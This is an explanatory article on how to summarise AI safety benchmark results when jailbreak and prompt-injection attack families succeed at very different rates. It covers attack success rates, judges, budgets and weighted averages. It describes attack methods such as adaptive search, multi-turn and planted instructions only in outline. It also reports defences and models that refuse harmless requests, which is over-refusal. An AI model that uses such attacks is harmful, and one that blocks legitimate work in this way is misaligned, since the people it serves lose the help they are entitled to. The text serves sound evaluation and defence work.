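# How to Summarise AI Safety Benchmark Results When Attack Types Give Very Different Outcomes

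## Attacks, defences and the table of results

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how well an AI model resists misuse. Testers send the model requests that it should refuse, many of them disguised, and count how often it complies. Research papers, developers' safety documents and public leaderboards usually report the result as a single percentage for each model.

A single percentage is enough when a model resists every type of attack about equally well, but few models do. A defence may stop nearly every attack of one type and almost none of another, and then the average is far from both results. Deciding what to report instead takes both security engineering and statistics. Statisticians faced the same problem long ago in medicine, where trials of the same treatment often disagree.

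### From a request to a score

A benchmark starts from a dataset, here a fixed list of harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or writing malware. An attack changes how a request is presented but not its aim. It may wrap the request in a role play, encode it, spread it over several messages, or add a string of characters, found by a search program, that weakens refusals. Attacks that work in similar ways form an attack family. The altered request goes to a model with a defence, which is anything that makes the model harder to misuse, such as extra training, a filter on incoming messages, a separate guard model that screens what goes in or comes out, or several of these together. The model answers or refuses, and a judge (a person, a simple rule or another AI model) decides whether the attacker got what they wanted.

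All this describes a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone else, who has planted an instruction in a web page or document that the model reads for the user. The attack succeeds if the model carries out that instruction. Scoring works the same way for both.

The headline figure is the attack success rate, or ASR, and lower is safer. Evaluators compute it in two ways. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and test of guard systems, define it as the share of attempts that get past the defence and draw out a harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common alternative that counts requests:

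ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of harmful requests, and sᵢ is 1 if at least one attempt at request i succeeds and 0 if none does. Counting requests instead of attempts can change the ASR a great deal. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests, and succeeds exactly once on 50 requests and never on the other 50. The ASR is 5% if we count attempts (50 successes in 1,000) and 50% if we count requests (50 broken out of 100).

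### One defence, many results

A benchmark that tests several defences against several attack families produces a table with one ASR in each cell. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin et al., 2026) reports such a table for prompt injection, with eight defences and thirteen datasets. The figures below are for one dataset, Qasper, which has 100 questions about long documents. The attacker used either a fixed template that combines several known tricks, the planted instruction alone, or an adaptive attack, in which a second AI model rewrites the instruction based on how the defence reacted. The last column gives the model's score, out of 1, for answering the user's question when there is no attack.

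| Defence | ASR, fixed template | ASR, bare instruction | ASR, adaptive attack | Usefulness, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 10% | 99% | 0.28 |
| PISanitizer | 1% | 5% | 75% | 0.28 |
| SecAlign++ | 1% | 1% | 24% | 0.21 |
| DataFilter | 8% | 7% | 3% | 0.19 |
| PromptArmor | 25% | 10% | 75% | 0.28 |
| DataSentinel | 1% | 2% | 4% | 0.04 |
| PromptGuard | 25% | 10% | 79% | 0.28 |
| Attention-Tracker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
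| PIGuard | 22% | 10% | 83% | 0.28 |

PISanitizer tries to find and remove planted text before the model reads the document. Its ASR is 1% under the template and 75% under the adaptive attack, so testers who used only one of these attacks would report an accurate but incomplete result. On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, PromptGuard's ASR is 0% under the template, 24% under the bare instruction and 100% under the adaptive attack.

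### The defence that refuses everything

Judged by ASR alone, Attention-Tracker is clearly the best defence in the table. The last column explains its low ASR, since the model answered none of the users' questions usefully with that defence in place. Over all thirteen datasets, the model's usefulness averaged 0.15, against 0.74 without a defence.

Any defence can reach an ASR of 0% by blocking every message, because ASR is calculated only from harmful requests. Evaluators therefore also need the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks. A defence that blocks every message has a false refusal rate of 100%.

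Less extreme versions of this turn up in real tests. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) had a judge score answers from 0 (no help at all) to 10 (full compliance). Llama Guard, a guard model, lowered the average score on attacked requests from 6.65 to 1.30, the safest result of any defence they compared, but it also lowered the score on ordinary questions from 8.62 to 1.10. They warn that these drops may come from the thresholds and implementation they chose. The warning looks justified, because Llama Guard blocked only about 30% of attacks on average when it screened incoming messages in tests by Wang and colleagues. The model would apparently have refused most of those anyway, since the average attack success rate only fell from 23.7% without the guard to 22.7% with it. In a milder case, Anthropic reports that its model Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably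 than Sonnet 4.6 did on coding tests related to hacking, but also has a higher rate of over-refusal.

The false refusal rate also depends on the test set. Wang and colleagues used 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless requests worded to look dangerous. Reš and colleagues used short everyday questions from Quora. An oversensitive filter would do much worse on the requests that look dangerous than on the everyday questions.

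### Why the cells differ

In a systematization of knowledge (SoK) survey, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 272 studies of attacks and defences. They treat an attack success rate (ASR) as the result of the whole set-up (model, attack, defence, dataset and judge), and consider two ASRs directly comparable only if all of these and their settings match. For a given model and defence, four things affect the ASR.

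Most defences exploit a particular weakness in an attack, so the summary explains how the attack works first. SmoothLLM, for instance, makes small random changes to the characters of a message. This should disrupt an attack that depends on an exact string, and in tests by Wang and colleagues it cut the success rate of one such attack from 13% to 2%. But the same changes leave a persuasive conversation readable. GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons step by step about a message before letting it through, had the lowest average attack success rate in those tests, 13.5%, with 0% on three of the nine attacks. On a multi-turn attack, where each message can look innocent by itself, it let through 92%, compared with 91% for the model without any guard.

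The gap between attack families persists in much stronger models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. Static disguises such as encodings and stock role plays succeeded in 0.17% of attempts. An adaptive search, which tries many rewordings and keeps the promising ones, succeeded in 8.52%, about fifty times as often.

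ASR also depends on the attacker's budget. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of budget on a small open model. An attack that repeatedly samples random variations of the request succeeded on 43.5% of requests within 5 calls to the model and 96.0% within 100. A tree search did better within 5 calls (60.5%) but worse within 100 (91.5%). *MT-JailBench* (2026) concludes that, for multi-turn attacks that rely heavily on search, ASR partly measures how much searching the tester allowed.

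The formula is a rough guide, because real attempts are seldom independent. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without added safeguards, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. If attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate would have passed 99% by the 24th. Presumably some test cases were far harder to break than others, and more attempts did little against those. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

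A third source of difference is the requests or, in prompt injection, the documents and tasks. With DataFilter as the defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 3% of the time on Qasper, while the same kind of attack succeeded 93% of the time on SQuAD v2. The subject of a jailbreak request has a similar effect. Franco found that persuasion, used once with no follow-up, worked on 7.63% of requests put to the model Fable 5.1, but on 45.6% of those that asked for help with psychological manipulation.

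The success rate depends on the judge. The crudest kind searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues found that translating requests into little-used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by that rule, but 2.7% of the time according to an AI judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the answers they read had only translated the request back into English, so they counted as successes under the first rule despite giving no help. The result can also depend on which version of the request the judge sees. Hong and colleagues had a judge model score the same saved answers twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the attacker's disguised version, and the success rate differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. Judges make plain mistakes too, which add further error to every cell of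 the table.

These differences carry over into any overall figure. Reš and colleagues tested their own defence, AlcaTRAz, which inserts punctuation marks at chosen places in a message, on 33 open models and 22 attacks. Without the defence, the median score on the 0–10 scale was 4 or less for requests in other languages and 10 for the two strongest attacks. With it, the median fell from 9 to 2 for a cipher attack and from 9 to 3 for an attack built on invented citations, but was still 8 for an attack that searches at random for a working string of characters. That last result contrasts with the success of SmoothLLM, which also alters characters, so the family of an attack is not enough to predict how well a defence will work against it.

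Reš and colleagues conclude that aggregate success rates "conflate defense quality with benchmark composition". Removing weak attacks from a benchmark worsens the overall score and adding more improves it, even though the defence is unchanged. Hong and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-5.2, with no added defence, had an average ASR of 4.7% over sixteen attacks. One adaptive attack reached 41.8%, which accounts for more than half of that average.

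### Two invented defences

The following example uses invented figures to show the difficulty. A company has one model and two candidate defences, A and B. Its testers try six attack families against the model without a defence and then with each one, using the same requests, budgets and judge. "Optimised suffixes" are strings of characters that a search program tunes and adds after the request, and "direct requests" are undisguised. Each cell gives successes out of attempts.

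| Attack family (invented data) | Undefended | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 100/500 (20%) | 5/500 (1%) | 75/500 (15%) |
| Role play | 120/200 (60%) | 10/200 (5%) | 40/200 (20%) |
| Encodings | 50/100 (50%) | 10/100 (10%) | 20/100 (20%) |
| Optimised suffixes | 40/100 (40%) | 5/100 (5%) | 25/100 (25%) |
| Multi-turn | 40/50 (80%) | 30/50 (60%) | 15/50 (30%) |
| Adaptive search | 45/50 (90%) | 40/50 (80%) | 20/50 (40%) |

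The rows are of very unequal size because direct requests are easy to run, not because anyone at the company thinks they matter ten times as much as multi-turn attacks. Real benchmarks have unequal rows for similarly practical reasons. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, runs each of its 22 attack families in as many scenarios as the family fits, so the two largest get 176 runs each and the specialised ones get fewer. Its documentation states that these frequencies do not reflect importance. In Franco's study, the static disguises account for 46,956 attempts and the tree search for 7,826, because the study applied each of six disguises to the whole list of requests.

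Defence A cuts the success rate of direct requests from 20% to 1% and does about as well against role play and suffixes, but it only cuts adaptive search from 90% to 80%. Defence B is mediocre against every attack family, with success rates between 15% and 40%.

Real defences can also change rank between attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares several safeguards under two attack families. Against a genetic search, which breeds new prompts from the best earlier ones, a guard model let through 3% of attempts, and a prompt that primes the model to refuse let through 75%. Against an attack in which another AI model writes the prompts, the guard let through about 19% and the priming prompt 7%. The genetic search used a median of 720 candidate prompts per request and the other attack used 24, so the comparison can't separate the effect of attack type from the effect of effort.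 Still, which of these two safeguards looks better depends on which attack was run.

The company has the same problem in deciding which defence is better. Leaving false refusals aside, A has the lower attack success rate in four families, which make up 900 of the 1,000 attempts. B has the lower rate in the other two, which broke the bare model most often and which a patient attacker would choose.

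## What a summary number is supposed to estimate

The company cannot choose between A and B until it decides what it wants to know about them. Statisticians call the quantity that a reported number should estimate an estimand. One table of results can be used to estimate several estimands, and *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) warns against treating a ranking under one as a ranking under another.

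### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a medical trial to illustrate the problem. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. These figures are indisputable as a description of the patients in the trial. A doctor who calls the new treatment better also claims that the difference would appear among other patients, and that three-year survival is the right measure of "better", whatever the side effects or the cost. Someone who reports ASRs of 65% and 40% and concludes that one attack is stronger, or one model safer, makes the same two kinds of claim, usually without stating them.

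Chouldechova and colleagues hold that a comparison of two ASRs is sound if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another, for example, fails this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. More data reduces random error, but it doesn't fix an incoherent comparison or a biased judge.

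To pin down the estimand, they define a threat model with three parts:

- **Success criteria.** A rule that settles, for any request and answer, whether the attacker really got something harmful. It stands for an ideal expert decision, which the judge in a benchmark only approximates.
- **A distribution of goals.** The harmful requests that matter and how often each occurs. The benchmark's dataset should be a sample from it.
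- **Conditions on the attacker.** What the attacker knows, can reach and can spend, including whether they may tune the attack on the target model itself or only on a different one.

The summary number should then estimate the probability that an attacker working under those conditions, with a goal drawn at random from that distribution, meets the success criteria. This probability also depends on how the evaluator combines several tries at one goal into a single success or failure.

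A criterion for harm can be precise and still be bad, and Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting an answer as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". The test requests can also be poorly chosen, because some aren't clearly harmful. In a large comparison of attacks by Junjie Chu and colleagues, even the least compliant model answered 31% of 160 supposedly harmful requests without any attack. One of those requests asked for tips on adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the list's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high ASR on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

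Testers who only want to find weaknesses don't need to define an estimand, because one harmful answer proves that a weakness exists.

### Four things a reader may want to know

**Expected harm over real traffic.** The goals are the harmful requests that users actually send, and the attacks are the ones they actually use. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company's model receives 10,000 harmful attempts a month, of which 9,900 are direct requests and 100 are adaptive searches. Defence A lets through 99 direct requests and 80 adaptive searches, for a total of 179. B lets through 1,485 and 40, for a total of 1,525. Harm also depends on how much damage each success does, and people who run an adaptive search may well want something worse than people who simply ask. If a successful adaptive search does more than about 35 times the damage of a successful direct request, B results in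 less harm than A.

The company can do this sum only if it knows its traffic, and only for attack families it has tested. Knowing its traffic also makes some otherwise doubtful comparisons valid. A higher ASR for adult content than for crime could just mean that the benchmark's requests about adult content are easier. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that if both sets of requests come from real use, the difference does reflect how often the system complies with each kind in practice.

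Rare failures are a further difficulty. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models handle billions a day. If one query in 10,000 draws a harmful answer, a test with 500 queries has a 95% chance of finding none, yet a million queries would produce about 100. Even for a single stream of traffic they separate three estimands: the highest probability of a bad answer among n queries, the share of queries whose probability is above some threshold, and the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once. The last of these is

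1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability of a bad answer to query i. Their method measures small probabilities on a test set and extrapolates from the largest ones. When they forecast the risk among 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts assume that deployment brings more queries of the same kind, so they do not cover attackers who learn from their failures.

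The risk from a determined attacker doesn't depend on how common each attack method is among other users, because the attacker picks the method. The relevant figure is either the worst-family rate, which is 80% for A and 40% for B, or the union rate, which is the share of requests on which at least one tested attack works.

A summary number may be meant to estimate the result on the next new attack. The table has no row for that attack, so the company would have to assume something about how a new family resembles the six old ones, and its estimate could be no better than that assumption.

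**The benefit of the defence over no defence.** This estimand involves two success rates, one with the defence and one without.

### Remaining risk and reduction

Adaptive search succeeds 90% of the time with no defence. The remaining risk is 80% with A and 40% with B, so A reduces the risk by 10 percentage points and B by 50. B does better on both measures in this row, but the two measures give different results across the table as a whole.

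| Attack family (invented data) | Undefended | A: remaining | A: reduction | B: remaining | B: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 20% | 1% | 19 points | 15% | 5 points |
| Role play | 60% | 5% | 55 points | 20% | 40 points |
| Encodings | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 20% | 30 points |
| Optimised suffixes | 40% | 5% | 35 points | 25% | 15 points |
| Multi-turn | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 30% | 50 points |
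| Adaptive search | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 40% | 50 points |

B leaves the least risk on direct requests, but it also contributes least there, because the bare model already refused 80% of them. It leaves the most risk on adaptive search, even though it removes as much risk there as on any other attack type. Someone deciding whether the product is safe to release needs to know the remaining risk, while someone deciding whether B is worth its cost and false refusals needs to know how much risk it removes.

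A reduction can be absolute, as in the table, or relative. On adaptive search, B cuts the success rate by 50 points, a relative reduction of 56%. Medical statisticians face the same choice. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in the handbook of the medical review organisation Cochrane, reports that relative effects vary less from trial to trial, on average, than absolute ones. Readers find absolute effects easier to apply, but converting between the two requires the baseline risk, meaning the risk without the treatment.

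The choice between relative and absolute effects matters when the company replaces its model. Suppose adaptive search succeeds only 40% of the time against the new model with no defence. If B keeps its relative effect, the rate falls to about 18%. Keeping its absolute effect would put the rate at minus 10%, which is impossible. For A, the two assumptions give 36% and 30%. The medical finding concerns treatments and patients, and may not carry over to guard models. Still, a reported reduction is of little use to others unless the undefended rate is reported too.

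### Repeated tries

The estimand also includes the number of tries. An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, by the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the success rate per try and K is the number of tries.

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues proposed an attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings under which the model writes its answer. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, they reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89, against 0.31 for a well-known optimised-suffix attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, for each request, the new attack drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model selected the most harmful-looking one for the judge. The suffix attack ran for 500 steps of optimisation and then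 got a single answer. So 0.89 estimates how often the most harmful-looking of 392 answers succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often a single answer does. A request that yields a harmful answer once in a hundred tries would almost certainly count as a success for the first attack and a failure for the second. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but these two numbers are not evidence that it is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give the suffix attack 392 tries, using the suffixes it produced during optimisation.

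They then repeated part of the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, with 49 answers per request under every setting. The single-answer ASR stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose steeply as the settings made the answers more varied. More variety lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from almost zero to slightly higher, which made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely for those requests.

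This is why nobody can work out a many-try ASR from a single-try average. Take three invented sets of requests, each with a single-try ASR of 1%:

| How the 1% arises (invented data) | ASR with 1 try | ASR with 392 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has p = 0.01 | 1% | 98% |
| Half have p = 0.02, the rest 0 | 1% | 50% |
| One in ten has p = 0.1, the rest 0 | 1% | 10% |

For a given average, the formula gives its highest value when all requests are equally hard. Any difference in difficulty lowers the true figure.

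Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model that difference directly. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the outcomes of n tries per request. For a large number of tries N, the share of requests that still hold out then shrinks as a power of N:

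1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^a

The exponent a comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests are nearly impossible to break. If an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 tries and a is 0.4, the formula predicts about 84% after 1,000. Using 100 tries per request, the formula predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The curve describes one combination of attack, model, judge and dataset, and a tester who changes any of these has to fit it again.

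Because the exponent differs between attacks, their ranking can depend on the budget. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random small changes to the text of a request did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM with one try but better with 15. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on the small open model Vicuna. Under the original budgets, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led one based on nested fiction by 64% to 32%. When both could submit at most five answers, the rewriting attack trailed by 16% to 66%. Nguyen and colleagues had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the limit on answers is not the whole explanation.

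Showing that an elaborate attack helps therefore requires a baseline with the same number of tries. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, each of 17 attacks had about 50 chances per request, while the unmodified requests had one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 chances too, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and reached an ASR of 0.83 by resampling alone. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6. The two studies judged answers differently, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. The 0.83 probably overstates the danger, because many of the 160 requests, which were the same in both studies, were harmless. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model with 50 more clearly harmful requests and drew 100 answers to each. The share of requests with at least one success was 50% according to an AI judge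 with written criteria, about 42% according to one researcher's informal reading, and 100% under the refusal-phrase rule.

### Errors by the judge

Suppose that a share t of attempts truly succeed. The judge recognises some fraction of them, its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly marks as successes some fraction of the remaining attempts, its false positive rate (FPR). The reported figure is the sum of the two groups:

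expected ASR = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally safe systems, each with a true rate of 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly but makes different mistakes on each. On the first system, its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, so the expected ASR is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On the second, its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30, so the expected ASR is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The expected ASRs differ by 14 points even though the systems are equally safe, and the judge's overall accuracy does not reveal the error because it is the same for both.

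*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge inflates low success rates and deflates high ones. With an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 0.9, the switch occurs at a true rate of 0.75. This error matters most for strong defences. If 1% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of only 0.05, the expected ASR is 5.85%, and about 85% of the recorded successes are judge errors.

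Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

t = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For both systems in the example this gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, as it should. The correction comes from Rogan and Gladen (1978) and requires a sample of answers that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge does little better than chance. An error of 2 points in the ASR becomes an error of about 3 points in the corrected rate when the denominator is 0.6, and 20 points when it is 0.1.

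Repeated tries give the attacker more chances to succeed, but they also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors would count 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 tries each, even if every answer were harmless.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much real judges' accuracy varies between attacks. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 requests from the benchmark HarmBench, and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. They then compared four widely used AI judges with those labels on a subset in which half the answers were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was often close to that and varied with the combination of attack and model. On answers to direct requests, HarmBench's own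 judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, since they were almost unanimously wrong on some requests. In one comparison, an attack that samples very many answers had the highest reported ASR, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its recorded successes that human labels confirmed.

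The accuracy figures are lower than a typical benchmark would produce, because people labelled only answers that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. It also left out every successful attack that the first judge had missed, so the correction could lower an ASR but never raise it. The finding that the errors are uneven holds despite these limits, and uneven errors distort comparisons. The researchers did not test defences, but they suspect that defences which make a model produce garbled text would cause judges to make more errors, which would directly affect a choice such as the one between A and B.

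Which attack ranks highest can also depend on the scoring procedure. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with a refusal-phrase rule, a trained classifier, and an AI judge with written criteria. Translation into little-used languages ranked first under the rule and the classifier (62.7%) but last under the AI judge. Persuasion ranked first under the AI judge, at 52.7%, but scored 6.7% under the classifier. The classifier was not consistently more lenient than the AI judge, since the nested-fiction attack scored 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the judge. Nguyen and colleagues stress that such disagreement does not show which procedure is wrong. If the procedures make different errors in measuring the same thing, labelled data can correct them. If they define success differently, the ASRs have different estimands and no correction will make them comparable.

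### When results should stay separate

In medicine, Cochrane's *Synthesizing the results of included studies* requires reviewers to combine trials only when the patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes are similar enough for the combined result to be meaningful. Reviewers can still average trials that differ if they can state the question that all the trials address. Cochrane EPOC's *Synthesising results when meta-analysis does not make sense* lists reasons not to average results, including missing information, differences that would make the average meaningless, and unexplained variation that would make it misleading.

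This rule also applies to attack success rates (ASRs). An evaluator should not average a best-of-392 rate with a single-try rate, or a rate based on refusal phrases with one based on useful harmful content. Jailbreak and prompt injection rates should also be kept apart, because the attackers and victims are different, as should results from judges whose error rates on the attacks in question have not been measured. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* argues more broadly that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can make it impossible to compare attacks or defences fairly. If the testers kept a record of every attempt, others can fix some of these mismatches by recomputing the ASR for fewer tries or running a new judge on the saved answers. When only the percentages are available, an evaluator should report them separately, each with its conditions.

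Within each row of the company's table, A and B faced the same requests, budget and judge, so comparing them is sound as long as the judge errs equally often on both. Averaging across rows is harder to justify. One attempt at adaptive search may take hundreds of calls to the model, while a direct request takes one, so the average mixes very different amounts of effort. It is meaningful only if the company can say what population of attackers it represents.

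## Averages and the weights inside them

Any arithmetic average of the company's table multiplies each family's success rate by a weight and adds up the results:

average ASR = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆

Here r₁ to r₆ are the success rates of the six attack families, and the weights w₁ to w₆ add up to 1. The weights describe the population of attacks that the average is about, just as the distribution of goals in the threat model of Chouldechova and colleagues describes the population of requests. Anyone who publishes an average is therefore making a claim about how much each attack family matters, even if they never thought about the weights.

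Some evaluators choose their weights deliberately. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run an online shop, combines three component scores with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which its developers write "encode a judgment about what matters in store operation". More often the weights are a by-product of how the testers collected their data. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) separates target weights, which define the quantity to be estimated, from sampling shares, which determine where the data come from. The two need not match, because extra attempts make a family's rate more precise without making the family more important. The company can give adaptive search half the weight even though it makes up only 50 of the 1,000 attempts.

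### Four averages of one table

Four common summaries of the company's table give these results:

| Summary (invented data) | Defence A | Defence B | Safer defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 10.0% | 19.5% | A |
| Family average | 26.8% | 25.0% | B |
| Median | 7.5% | 22.5% | A |
| Geometric mean | 10.3% | 23.8% | A |

The pooled rate is all successes divided by all attempts, which is 10% for A (100 out of 1,000) and 19.5% for B (195 out of 1,000). It weights each attack type by its share of the attempts, so direct requests get 50% and adaptive search gets 5%. A defence therefore does well on this measure by blocking the attack types that testers ran most often. Direct requests alone account for 7 of the 9.5 points between A and B.

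The same thing happens with real data. In Franco's tests of Opus 4.8, static disguises account for six times as many attempts as the adaptive search. Pooling all the attempts gives a success rate of 1.4%, while averaging the two attack types' rates with equal weight gives 4.3%.

The family average gives each family a weight of one sixth and puts B ahead by 1.8 points. Equal weighting is still a judgement that multi-turn attacks matter exactly as much as direct requests. If the attempts are independent, the gap has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 2.5 points, so these data can't show which defence has the lower family average.

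Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, compute both kinds of average for a commercial attack detector tested on 16 public datasets and treat a large gap between them as a sign that results are uneven across datasets. In the company's table, the gap is 16.8 points for A and 5.5 points for B, so this warning would apply more strongly to A.

The median is the middle value or, with six families as here, the midpoint of the third and fourth values. It ignores the extremes, so A's median would still be 7.5% if multi-turn attacks and adaptive search succeeded every time. This makes the median useful when an extreme value is probably a mistake, such as a misrecorded result, but a poor choice when the extreme value comes from the attack that a determined attacker would use.

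### The geometric mean and an old dispute

The geometric mean of six rates is the sixth root of their product. Its use for benchmarks goes back to a dispute among computer engineers in the 1980s. They rated a computer by timing it on several programs and dividing each time by a reference machine's time on the same program. Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued in *How not to lie with statistics* that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean.

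When attack success rates are compared by averaging their ratios, the defence that looks worse can depend on which one is the reference. For example, if B's rate is 15 times A's on direct requests and half of A's on multi-turn attacks, the mean ratio of B to A across these two attack types is 7.75, and B looks far worse. The ratios of A to B are 1/15 and 2, which have a mean of 1.03, so A now looks slightly worse. The geometric mean is 2.7 for B to A and 1/2.7 for A to B, so B looks worse whichever defence is the reference.

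Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". What matters to someone with work to do is the total time it takes, and the geometric mean isn't proportional to that. Smith took an example from Fleming and Wallace in which one program has a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4:

| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
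|---|---|---|---|
| Time, first program | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time, second program | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Processor Y is the slowest by the arithmetic mean and the fastest by the geometric mean. Smith advised combining the raw results before making any comparison with a reference machine.

The same advice applies to defences. Suppose the company wants to know what fraction of the undefended risk remains. If it calculates this fraction for each family and averages the six results, 35% remains with A and 49% with B. If it averages the success rates first and then divides by the undefended average of 56.7%, 47% remains with A and 44% with B. The second method reflects the number of attacks that would get through if each family were equally common, which corresponds to Smith's total time.

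Another problem with a geometric mean of the success rates themselves is that it reflects only the proportional size of a change. If A's rate on direct requests fell from 1% to 0.2%, the geometric mean would fall from 10.3% to 7.9%. It would fall by the same amount if A's rate on adaptive search fell from 80% to 16%. The family average would drop by 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 10.7 in the second.

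A geometric mean is zero if any of the rates in it is zero. If A had blocked all 500 direct requests, its geometric mean would be 0%, even though adaptive search still succeeded 80% of the time. The true success rate for direct requests might be above zero, because a small test can easily miss a rare success. Evaluators can replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends on the number they pick. Using 0.1% gives a geometric mean of 7.0%, and using 0.01% gives 4.8%.

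With a geometric mean, counting blocked attacks instead of successful ones can change the ranking. The geometric mean of the shares blocked is 63.3% for A and 74.5% for B, which puts B ahead. An arithmetic mean always gives the same ranking for both counts.

### The break-even weight

If the choice between A and B depends on the weights, the company can calculate where the answer changes. Put the four families on which A does better in one group and the two on which B does better, multi-turn attacks and adaptive search, in another, and average the families within each group. In the first group A's rate is 5.25% and B's is 20%, so A is ahead by 14.75 points. In the second, A's is 70% and B's is 35%, so B is ahead by 35 points. If w is the total weight of the second group, A has the lower average as long as

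14.75 × (1 − w) > 35 × w

which means that w must be below 14.75 / 49.75, or about 29.6%. The pooled rate gives the second group a weight of 10% and the family average gives it 33.3%. The two summaries disagree because their weights fall on either side of this break-even point.

The weights inside each group also matter, though less. A's lead in the first group ranges from 10 points (encodings) to 20 (optimised suffixes), and B's lead in the second is 30 or 40 points. A is therefore ahead if the second group has less than 20% of the total weight, and B is ahead if it has more than 40%, whatever the weights within the groups.

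The weights can reflect how much damage each type of attack does as well as how often it occurs, as in the earlier sum of expected harm. B may then rank higher even where multi-turn attacks and adaptive searches are rare.

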